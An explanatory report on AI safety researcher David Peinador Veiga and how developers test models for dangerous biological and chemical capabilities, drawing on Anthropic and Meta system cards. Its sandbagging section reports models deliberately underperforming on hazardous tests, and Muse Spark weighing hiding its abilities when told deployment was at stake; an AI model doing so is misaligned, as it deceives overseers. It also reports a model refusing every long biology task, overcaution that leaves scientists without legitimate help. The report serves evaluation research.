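# David Peinador Veiga on measuring dangerous scientific capabilities of AI systems

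## David Peinador Veiga's career and the sources for his views

David Peinador Veiga trained as a theoretical physicist and works on AI safety at Lila Sciences, which builds AI systems for scientific research. He leads the technical design of tests of whether an AI system can do biology, chemistry or materials science that could cause serious harm. He also mentors researchers in MATS, an AI safety fellowship, and the project descriptions he wrote for it are the fullest public statement of his views on such tests.

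A language model that can explain to a vaccine developer why a batch of cells died can explain it just as well to someone who intends harm. Companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic and Meta, therefore test before a release how much their models could help such a person, and they publish at least part of the results. Peinador Veiga first built tests that featured in those two companies' reports. He now works at a company that wants AI systems to do new science, a goal that makes the testing considerably harder.

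### The basic concepts

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm. In the simplest form, an evaluator asks the model questions, such as why a cell culture failed to grow, and grades the replies against known correct answers. More demanding forms give the model software tools and a task with many steps. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards (Meta calls its version a Safety and Preparedness Report). Developers largely decide how much a system card discloses, and *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, attempts to change that. Its premise is that trust in AI development depends on the public seeing what the evaluations test, how developers run them and how the results inform decisions. *STREAM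 (ChemBio)* draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

To choose tests sensibly, an evaluator needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause what harm, by which steps, and where an AI system would help. One threat model might describe a lone person without laboratory training who wants to grow a known pathogen. Another might describe a well-funded team of specialists who want to alter one. A test of how well an AI system teaches basic laboratory skills is relevant to the lone novice but nearly worthless for the team, whose members already have those skills. Peinador Veiga, in *LILA (David Peinador Veiga)*, describes threat models as "theoretical frameworks that aim to map the risk space before selecting representative tasks", so the evaluator works out the harm before writing the questions.

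Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 of 100 similar novices complete it when they also have a language model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can answer every exam question correctly and still provide no uplift if people could have found the same answers with a search engine.

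Most of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. A technique that helps a harmless virus carry a gene into a patient's cells might also help somebody make a dangerous virus more infectious. Removing such knowledge from a model would make it less useful to the scientists who pay for it, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a capability. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a separate program that flags hazardous text) over its inputs and outputs, or monitor what it does over a long task. Peinador Veiga usually calls these measures "guardrails" or "mitigations".

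### From theoretical physics to Lila Sciences

Peinador Veiga earned his PhD in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London. His physics papers concern the double copy, a relation that lets physicists derive results about gravity by combining two copies of a result from a gauge theory. Gauge theories describe electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. In *The Classical Double Copy of a Point Charge* (2020), he and four co-authors worked out which gravitational field corresponds to the electric field of a single charge. In *Weyl Double Copy for Gravitational Waves* (2021), he and another group showed that a version of the relation holds for a class of gravitational waves.

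His next known work was in biosafety. MATS's *David Peinador Veiga*, a two-paragraph biography, credits him with biosafety evaluations, built "in his previous role", that featured in the system cards of Meta's model Muse Spark and of several versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. MATS doesn't name the employer or the evaluations, and gives no dates. The system cards therefore show the kind of testing he contributed to, but readers can't tell which tests were his.

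His title at Lila is Scientist, AI Safety. According to his MATS biography, he leads the design and implementation of dangerous capability evaluations and measures how well guardrails and other mitigations work. The biography mentions harm from misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm, and from "unintended failure modes", in which the system does something dangerous that nobody asked for. It also describes a core challenge of the job as looking past what models can do today to what their emerging scientific reasoning might enable, in the hands of an adversary or when something goes wrong.

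Lila's recruitment notices give some idea of the team around him. Lila Sciences' *Senior/ Principal Research Scientist, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences* describes a safety team that will work with the company's science, model-training and laboratory-integration groups to prepare for risks from "scientific superintelligence", the company's name for its goal. The team will first develop a safety strategy tailored to Lila, including its own evaluations and safeguards. Another notice lists publications at the main machine-learning conferences "or model release system cards" among the things that would strengthen an application. The company therefore credits contributions to a system card much as it does a conference paper, which may partly explain how someone can have a substantial record in this field and almost no papers on it.

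The main source for Peinador Veiga's views is the set of descriptions he wrote, in the first person, for his MATS streams. These are recruitment texts meant to interest applicants in problems he considers open, and they give no data or citations for their claims. The only other source is a shorter biography, which MATS wrote in the third person. Web searches on his name found no talk, essay or paper by him on AI, and no named fellow or finished project from his streams.

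### MATS and the three versions of his stream

MATS stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. The organisation that runs it describes itself in its Winter 2027 announcement as an educational research nonprofit, and MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It divides its fellowship into tracks, which are broad research areas, and each track into streams. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Each fellow does an independent project, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, usually submits a research plan midway and presents the work at a closing symposium. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied for this extension in recent cohorts received it.

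Since autumn 2026 Peinador Veiga's stream has been part of the Biosecurity track, which MATS opened that season. MATS said it opened the track because biological AI models, AI design tools and language models that increasingly help with laboratory work are bringing dangerous capabilities closer faster than existing defences can absorb. It wants projects with a realistic chance of changing outcomes within 6 to 12 months. It also expects fellows to take infohazards (information that could do damage if it spread) seriously and to follow an agreed framework for publication and disclosure. A fellow who found a reliable way to get dangerous chemistry information from a model might well publish only part of it.

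The stream has appeared on the MATS site in three versions. The oldest, MATS's *David Peinador Veiga*, is a stream page with the same title as the biography. It most likely belongs to the Summer 2026 cohort, which ran from June through August, because its address ends in 10, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's admissions, numbers the summer 2026 cohort 10.0 and the autumn cohort 11.0. The second version, Peinador Veiga's *David Peinador Veiga*, can be dated more firmly, because the same summary of the stream appears on the Biosecurity track's page for the programme of September 28 to December 4, 2026. These two versions also mention a "Winter 2026 cohort", but that line is template text and doesn't help date them. The newest version, which has "LILA" in its title, names no cohort but probably belongs to Winter 2027, the next round for which MATS recruited,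 which runs from January 19 to April 10.

The summer description is two sentences long. The stream would measure how models perform on scientific tasks that could pose safety risks and how well guardrails work, and projects were "likely to focus on evaluating AI capabilities for science". The autumn description runs to several hundred words and has a wider aim, which includes catastrophic risk. It emphasises AI systems connected to laboratories and novel science (results that go beyond existing knowledge), and it invites fellows to build safeguards, whereas the summer description mentioned only measuring them. He kept the long description unchanged for Winter 2027, so it counts as one statement of his views that he has stood by for two rounds, not as two independent sources.

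In the long version, Peinador Veiga offers three directions: dangerous capability evaluations, risk mitigations and evaluation science. He expects a fellow to concentrate on one, though a project can draw on more. He keeps the directions broad because, he writes, the field is moving fast and he prefers to scope projects in detail shortly before the fellowship starts. He then pitches a few project ideas and helps the fellow choose. A fellow who already has an idea can work with him to narrow it to a feasible size.

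He warns applicants that they are unlikely to get access to Lila's internal infrastructure. They can consult subject-matter experts and build on open-source agent harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Outsiders could in principle repeat work done with open tools, but a finished project would probably provide little evidence about how Lila's own systems behave.

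### What he asks of fellows

The summer and autumn pages list the same requirements. Peinador Veiga rewrote them for the newest page, and the main differences are these:

| | Summer and Autumn 2026 | Newest page (probably Winter 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Experience with language models in research or applied projects; experience with evaluations preferred | Either hands-on experience building or running evaluations of language models, or experience applying AI to biology, chemistry or materials science |
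| Research | Research or academic experience, independence | At least one project whose direction the applicant drove; academia and industry both count |
| Programming | Python packages and version control | Sending many requests to a model at once, modifying an agent harness, sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment) |
| Statistics | Probability theory and significance tests | Reasoning in statistical terms, testing hypotheses, interpreting results |
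| Poor fit | People who work only in Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its output), or who want to work only on white-box models or reinforcement learning | No such list |

The older requirements would suit a capable programmer with some research experience who was willing to learn the rest. The newer ones require someone who has already done half of the job. Experience with evaluations used to be preferred and is now one of two ways to qualify, while skills such as sandboxing have gone from a bonus to part of the basic programming requirement. A chemist who has applied machine learning to molecules can now qualify without having built an evaluation, and an evaluator can qualify without a chemistry degree. Having both backgrounds appears further down the list, along with experience of specialised scientific tools and of safeguards such as content classifiers.

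As far as the stream descriptions show, Peinador Veiga's evaluations test a finished model from the outside, by giving it a task and some tools and examining what it does. That may be why he previously turned away people who wanted to do only white-box work, which studies a model's internal workings, or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He still welcomes experience with interpretability, the study of those same internal workings, as a route to safeguards.

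Peinador Veiga wants people who are comfortable turning vague questions into experiments they can run, a requirement that appears on the newest page but not on the older ones. He calls this a key challenge in many problems in AI safety and evaluations. The requirement suits his own proposed projects, several of which he phrases as questions and leaves unanswered.

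## Testing a model's biological capabilities before release

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before it knows how people will try to misuse the model. It can't stage an attack, so it tests the model on tasks that stand in for parts of an attacker's work and adds safeguards if the model does too well. Peinador Veiga names threat models, task selection, elicitation and grading as steps between the feared attack and the test score. He wants researchers to spell out the assumptions they make when they infer real-world risk from a test result.

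### From threat model to score

Testing starts with a threat model, which specifies whose abilities the AI system would add to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used two, each tied to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a tier of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom the model would significantly help to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-4 concerns moderately resourced state programmes that might design new weapons or work much faster with the model's help. Anthropic measures this help against the tools available in 2023, so a model can provide uplift even if a rival's model already offers the same help.

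An evaluator then looks for tasks that the people in the threat model would struggle with. For the novices, Anthropic tested laboratory troubleshooting and plan writing. For the state programmes, it used harder computational biology and asked an expert to try to develop new ideas with the model. Peinador Veiga notes that the choice also depends on access to data, the available tools and the ability of the model under test. For the most sensitive tests in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, Meta, for example, preferred tasks that mattered to an attack, that AI could plausibly help with and that recurred across scenarios, but it excluded any task that its team couldn't build and test within the project. The results can therefore leave out an important step in an attack because it was too hard to turn into a test.

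Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic gave Claude search tools and biology software, studied its failed attempts and rewrote the prompts. Where it could, Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that cause refusals of harmful requests. An attacker might spend months looking for a prompt that works, so a developer that tried one careless prompt would underestimate the danger.

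Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but plans and designed DNA sequences are much harder because they can be partly right. On its longest tasks, Anthropic measured how close an output came to a working solution. Outside experts graded by hand the answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of them and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 18, but Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers.

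### What a threshold can and can't show

Most of Anthropic's tests in the May 2025 card are rule-out tests. The developer picks a task that any dangerous model would be able to do and sets a threshold score. If the model scores below it, the developer can conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A higher score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since it might still fail at some other step of the attack. To show that a model is dangerous, Anthropic uses rule-in tests, which have higher thresholds and typically involve trials with human participants.

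In a trial run by Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only average. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

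Claude Opus 4 therefore fell below the lower threshold. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution and released Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard. The precaution was sensible, because the trial was hardly precise enough to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8, with so few people in each group and a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control and Opus 4 scores. Yet every participant's plan had at least one critical failure. The model hadn't helped anyone in the trial write a workable plan, and Anthropic could claim at most that it couldn't rule out the danger.

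The thresholds are also uncertain. Anthropic says in the same card that it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Participants in expert discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said it is hard to establish how well people would do without AI, because biological data are noisy and much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and rarely write it down.

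### Which tests are Peinador Veiga's

The cards don't fill the gap in MATS's biography of Peinador Veiga, because Anthropic and Meta credit the tests to outside organisations rather than individual evaluators. Three of those organisations, Faculty, SecureBio and Deloitte, appear in both Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's report, so the overlap doesn't identify a single employer. A web search for his name and Faculty finds only MATS's pages about him. The specific tests he built are therefore unknown, and the Faculty tests described below are only examples of the kind of work his biography mentions.

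### Six computational biology tasks for Claude

Faculty, a London company, worked with Anthropic on six "short-horizon computational biology tasks", which belong to the ASL-4 threat model. In each one, the model must carry out several steps of analysis or design related to pathogens. It works in an isolated software environment with specialist tools, such as programs that compare genetic sequences or predict how a protein folds. It must also search large biological databases and fix its own mistakes. Graders score the output on a continuous scale, so a model that takes an unexpected route can still earn partial credit.

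Anthropic's outside partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each task. The lower bound is the rule-out bar. Staff from Anthropic and Faculty also read the transcripts, because a score alone doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

In May 2025, all the models tested, including Claude Opus 4, scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks. On one of the other two, half of the outputs from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were above it. According to the transcripts, models could sometimes get very high scores by finding the answer in the literature or remembering it from training. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could analyse an unfamiliar pathogen, and a remembered answer is little evidence of that. Anthropic concluded that both models were still far from speeding up this kind of work.

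Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reported that the model crossed three of the six thresholds, the same three Claude had crossed before. Anthropic also ran a separate trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a difficult virology protocol. It had registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important signal. Experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, just under the first threshold, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic decided that the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards.

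Three months later Claude Opus 4.6 became the first Claude model to cross the lower bound on all six tasks. Read strictly, the tasks could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic still judged the model to be below ASL-4, relying on quantitative risk modelling and on red-teaming, in which more than a dozen specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found that the model sped up research but didn't consistently produce new biological ideas, and that it invented citations and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

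The decision is defensible, because crossing a lower bound was never meant to prove that a model is dangerous. But it replaced a test that had a threshold set in advance with a judgement, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

### From ASL levels to the CB thresholds

Anthropic changed its rules that same month. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy puts less weight on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Later cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, which is close to the old ASL-3 definition. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

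Anthropic has since reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer text requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new threshold looks higher, since a model might help a good team considerably without being able to replace those specialists.

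In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities and didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the threshold's earlier wording, that admission would have been harder to reconcile with a finding that the model was below it.

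Outside reviewers checked the next finding, for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Most of Anthropic's case depended on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that a test of designing RNA sequences didn't draw out the model's full ability. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model could use one million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

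The finding for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, has the same form. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and says it doesn't reach CB-2. It still gave the model broader safeguards than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are on the same side of both thresholds. These safeguards also limit access to dual-use biology research. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 is well ahead of the two smaller models in the abilities needed to develop new weapons, so the company is evidently adjusting safeguards to differences that the two thresholds don't capture.

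Such restrictions hinder ordinary scientists. Anthropic had already released one model in two forms: Mythos 5.1, and Fable 5.1, which was for general use and had extra biology safeguards. In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks, and the model refused every long task and nearly every therapeutics task.

### Muse Spark's capabilities

Meta's report on Muse Spark covers the whole chain for a single release. Meta uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 differently from Anthropic. Its CB-1 is the spread of low- or medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill, and its CB-2 is help for highly skilled groups with high-impact weapons comparable to known ones. Meta's CB-3 covers new biological weapons, so it is the nearest equivalent of Anthropic's CB-2. Meta concentrated on its first two categories because people could use Muse Spark only through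 Meta's own products, not through an API, the interface that lets outside software call a model.

Most of the test suite measures dual-use skills. The scores below are percentages or points out of 100, and a higher score means a more capable model. Meta left out Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too many of the questions.

| Test | What it covers | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
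| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting laboratory work | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WMDP, biology | Conceptual dual-use knowledge | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Conceptual dual-use knowledge | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
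| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| SeqQA | Analysing DNA sequences with software | 97.3 | 96.5 | 93.7 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Designing DNA fragments | 96.8 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| ABC-Bench, liquid handling | Programming a laboratory robot | 92.3 | 84.4 | 93.1 |
| BioDesign Tools | Computational biology, average of five tasks | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

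BioDesign Tools, which Meta developed with Faculty and outside experts, closely resembles the six Claude tasks. The model works through several steps with biology software, and graders check whether the output has the right format and meets the technical constraints. They then score its quality, in some tasks by comparing it with a published correct answer. Raw measurements differ between tasks, so Meta converts them to a common scale, where zero is total failure and the top is enough accuracy for the wider biological task to succeed.

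Muse Spark came first on none of the five BioDesign Tools tasks, according to Meta's own figures. On one sequence-analysis task it scored 60, against 100 for GPT-5.4 and 90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta nevertheless describes it as level with or better than its peers on all but one task. If BioDesign Tools had been the only test, Muse Spark would have looked the least worrying of the three models.

Meta's rating depended much more on another set of tests, also built with Faculty, which it calls high-risk bottlenecks. These 44 tasks cover steps that would otherwise stop an attacker, and Meta ran them on an isolated computer cluster. Even the helpful-only version of Muse Spark often refused, so the testers changed its instructions until it cooperated. They counted a task as "possibly enabling" if the model's answers earned on average at least half of the available points, and as "likely enabling"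 from 70%. Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, which concern matters such as planning. (Meta's text gives 53% for the biological tasks, a share that no whole number out of 16 can produce.)

Nobody knows whether a score of half the points would enable an attack. Meta says experts disagreed about the tasks, the grading criteria and the level of success that would matter. It tested the model without tools, so the scores probably understate what a product with internet access could do. It also asked a separate group of consultants to review some of the tasks and answers, and they agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers.

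Meta rates a model "high risk" if its release could substantially contribute to any one of the threat scenarios. It gave Muse Spark that rating because it couldn't rule out such a contribution. A weak score on BioDesign Tools couldn't change the rating, since one plausible scenario is enough.

In the bottleneck tests, an unnamed open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, reached the lower mark on 8 of the chemical tasks, 9 of the biological ones and 12 of the operational ones. Meta takes the gap between this model and two weaker open-weight models as a sign that the tests are well calibrated. But if a free model can already do about as much as Muse Spark, safeguards on Muse Spark will do less to stop a determined attacker than the "high risk" rating might suggest. They still hinder people who would only use a popular chat product.

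### Muse Spark's safeguards and release

After the "high risk" rating, Meta added safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, deter persistent misuse and monitor users over time. It keeps some details secret to avoid weakening the safeguards. The main published evidence that they work is the refusal rate of Meta AI, the finished product built on Muse Spark.

Meta AI refused 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 about 75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%, though the figures for the last two vary slightly within the report. Meta AI also refused 99.4% of Meta's own chemical weapons prompts. Its lowest refusal rate was 86.7%, on virology questions that SecureBio had marked for refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6% of those questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%.

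These numbers show that the product refuses nearly all dangerous questions asked directly, but they are less informative about a patient attacker. Meta reports that refusal stayed high against five fixed jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals), but it put off testing chemistry and biology attacks that adapt to the model's replies. In a separate test on general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test used the model without the product's extra protections, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to Meta AI, but it is still a reason not to read 98.0% as the share of attackers who would fail.

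Meta concluded that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and it released the model. It had based its rating of the risk before safeguards on how well the model did dangerous work. For the rating after safeguards, which applies only to Meta AI, it published how often the product refused, but not how much the answers that weren't blocked could still help an attacker. Meta suspects that Muse Spark may pose similar risks for new biological weapons and has postponed a full assessment until a future deployment requires one.

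## Checking that a test measures the risk it is meant to measure

Meta's decision about Muse Spark depended on test scores, and a score supports a claim about danger only if the test measured what its designers thought it did. Peinador Veiga calls the research direction that deals with this problem evaluation science. It covers which risks the tests include, what form the answers take, and how an evaluator can notice that a test has stopped working. He cites no evidence for his claims, but other evaluators have published a good deal of relevant work.

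### Coverage

Peinador Veiga starts from the view that no set of evaluations can test every risk a system might pose. Threat models reduce the problem but don't remove it, because practical limits also affect which tasks are chosen.

The bottleneck tests for Muse Spark fit this description. Of the 16 biological tasks, 11 concern producing an agent and only one concerns releasing it. Of the 15 chemical tasks, 13 concern synthesis or purification, and Meta notes that several of the synthesis tasks share one format and differ only in the chemical agent. An attacker has to get through every stage, but some stages are covered by only one task. A total such as 8 out of 16 is therefore a much better measure of a model's capability in production than of its capability across a whole attack.

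Peinador Veiga wants evaluators to spell out the assumptions that connect a test score to a real-world risk, and there can be many of them. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, covers troubleshooting experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%. To conclude that o3 could help a novice grow a virus, an evaluator has to assume, with no evidence from the score, that the novice would notice the fault, describe it about as precisely as the expert who wrote the question, recognise a wrong answer and have the manual skill to follow a right one.

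### What each format captures

Most evaluations have traditionally used multiple-choice questions, which Peinador Veiga considers easy to grade but poorly suited to complex, messy tasks. At best they measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer, and sometimes not even that. In WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on dual-use biology, the longest option is correct 42% of the time, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), so a model that always chose it would beat the 25% expected from random guessing.

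*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which three models saw the answer options but not the questions. All three picked the correct option for 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Removing the 405 questions leaves 868 that are harder to answer from the options alone.

Some of the 405 may still be sound questions, because a model with enough knowledge can work out the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, therefore also has models guess the question. It flags an item only if models pick the right option but guess the question incorrectly.

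A test's format can also hide progress between models. OpenAI ran a version of VCT in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

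Long-form tests ask for a plan or a protocol, so the model has to produce the answer itself, which makes grading harder. For its bottleneck tests, Meta had an open-weight model grade every answer against an expert-validated rubric. That model was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers, and Meta doesn't report whether this affected the scores. The rubrics also listed critical failures, but Meta left these out of the published results because experts disagreed about how to define them. A plan could therefore earn most of the points despite containing a mistake that would make it fail.

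In a tool-use test the model must make something that works, such as a program or a DNA design, and software can often check the result. Peinador Veiga thinks long-form and tool-use tests measure capability more accurately because they are closer to how people use models. But he expects both to become "too artificial and limiting" soon, and he doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the evaluator still fixes the task, the tools and the end point in advance, whereas a real project lasts for weeks and fails in ways nobody anticipated. The tools also become outdated. Meta chose those for BioDesign Tools in early 2025 and says newer software around the model might raise the scores. Peinador Veiga asks what format could come next but doesn't propose one.

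### Saturation

A test is saturated when it has become so easy that it no longer separates current models. On WMDP-Bio, Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 88.4% and 90.1%. With 1,273 questions, a score near 89% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 points, which is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores. Meta says that frontier models have largely saturated the test.

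Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one on two tests can also reveal saturation. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored 85.9 on WMDP-Bio, only 2.5 points behind Muse Spark, but 26.1 on VCT, where Muse Spark scored 49.7. WMDP-Bio scores barely reflect the large difference between the two models in practical virology.

The fragment-design part of ABC-Bench, a tool-use test of molecular biology, has the same problem. Meta's scores for the three leading models range from 93.4 to 96.8 out of 100. Meta gives GPT-5.4 a score of 94.8, but the test's developers, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), report 0.91 in *ABC-Bench*, equivalent to 91 out of 100. The two scores differ by more than the gap between first and third place in Meta's table. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also ahead of GPT-5.4 in the developers' results but behind it in Meta's.

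Scores this high are well above the human experts' average of 0.33. But Liu and colleagues think they may have underestimated the experts, who had to write code for a job they would normally do by hand or with dedicated design software. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors, so beating their average is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The test also can no longer show that one leading model is more dangerous than another.

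### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, could make a dangerous model look safe. The typical sign is that the model does worse on hazardous subjects than expected from its general ability.

Meta first checked whether models could underperform deliberately when told to do badly on chemical and biological questions and normally on general knowledge. Muse Spark's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on the chemical and biological questions and by less than half a point on general knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similarly selective. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than three points, which may mean only that it didn't follow the instruction. A second model that read Muse Spark's written reasoning caught more than 90% of the cases where it successfully underperformed, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

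In the next experiment, Meta told Muse Spark that the results would affect its deployment, without instructing it to underperform. The harshest version added that earlier models had been shut down for showing too much expertise. Accuracy on the hazardous subjects then fell by 3.6 points on average, while accuracy on general knowledge didn't change. The fall was statistically significant on two of the six tests, WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem. In its written reasoning, the model considered hiding or limiting what it could do in 15.2% of the harshest cases. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a much higher rate of underperformance, 32%, in tests of its own that described how the results would decide deployment.

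On ordinary tests, which contain no such threats, Muse Spark's reasoning included a suspicion of being tested in at most 2.1% of cases, and Meta concluded that it didn't have enough evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. That is a fair reading of the data, but much of it depends on what the model wrote down. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the overall pattern of scores look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

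### Contamination

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well by recalling them. An evaluator who suspects this can check the transcripts for answers given without any work, or compare the model's scores on public questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty.

A test of machine-learning engineering built from old public competitions may partly measure whether models remember the solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 won a medal in 52.0% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.7% and Meta's Muse Spark in 15.8%. When Meta's staff read the transcripts, Claude and Gemini seemed in some cases to be recalling the winning solutions. Meta had kept those competitions out of several stages of Muse Spark's training, so part of the gap may come from differences in training data rather than engineering skill.

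Keeping the questions private prevents most contamination, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, with sensitive details removed if necessary. This would show readers what kind of task the test contains while keeping the rest private.

### Refusals and tool faults

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model refuses 30 of them and gets 56 of the other 70 right. Its score is 56% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, and 80% if the evaluator drops them. The model might have gotten all 30 refused questions wrong or all 30 right, so the share of the test it could answer correctly may be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

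Meta excludes refused questions when it calculates scores. It left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its table for refusing too often but kept GPT-5.4, which refused 11.2% of the questions in WMDP-Chem. GPT-5.4's score of 81.0 would be about 72 if refusals counted as wrong, and about 83 if it had answered all the refused questions correctly. Muse Spark scored 85.6, so it ranks above GPT-5.4 in either case.

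Whether refusals count as failures matters much more in the results of Liu and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on fragment design, but it refused more than half of the samples, so it would score below 0.50 if refusals counted as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would drop from 0.70 to less than 0.35, close to the human experts' score. Refusals can also depend on who runs the test. In another ABC-Bench task, on disguising DNA orders from safety screening, Meta left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because of refusals, but Liu and colleagues saw few refusals and reported a score of 0.78 for it.

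An evaluator should therefore publish the refusal rate next to the score and, where possible, test a helpful-only version of the model, which usually only the developer has. Refusals can also be hard to spot, because a model may submit an incomplete answer. Liu and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for cases where the tested model had cited safety concerns and submitted nothing or only part of an answer.

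Formatting and software faults can cause the same confusion. Meta used a second model to recover correct multiple-choice answers that its grading program couldn't read. When Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a laboratory robot, many of the errors were trivial, such as getting the exact name of a brand of plastic plate wrong. The model consistently fixed them after seeing the error message. A test that allowed only one attempt would have recorded those errors as an inability to do the biology.

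### Outside checks on developers' reports

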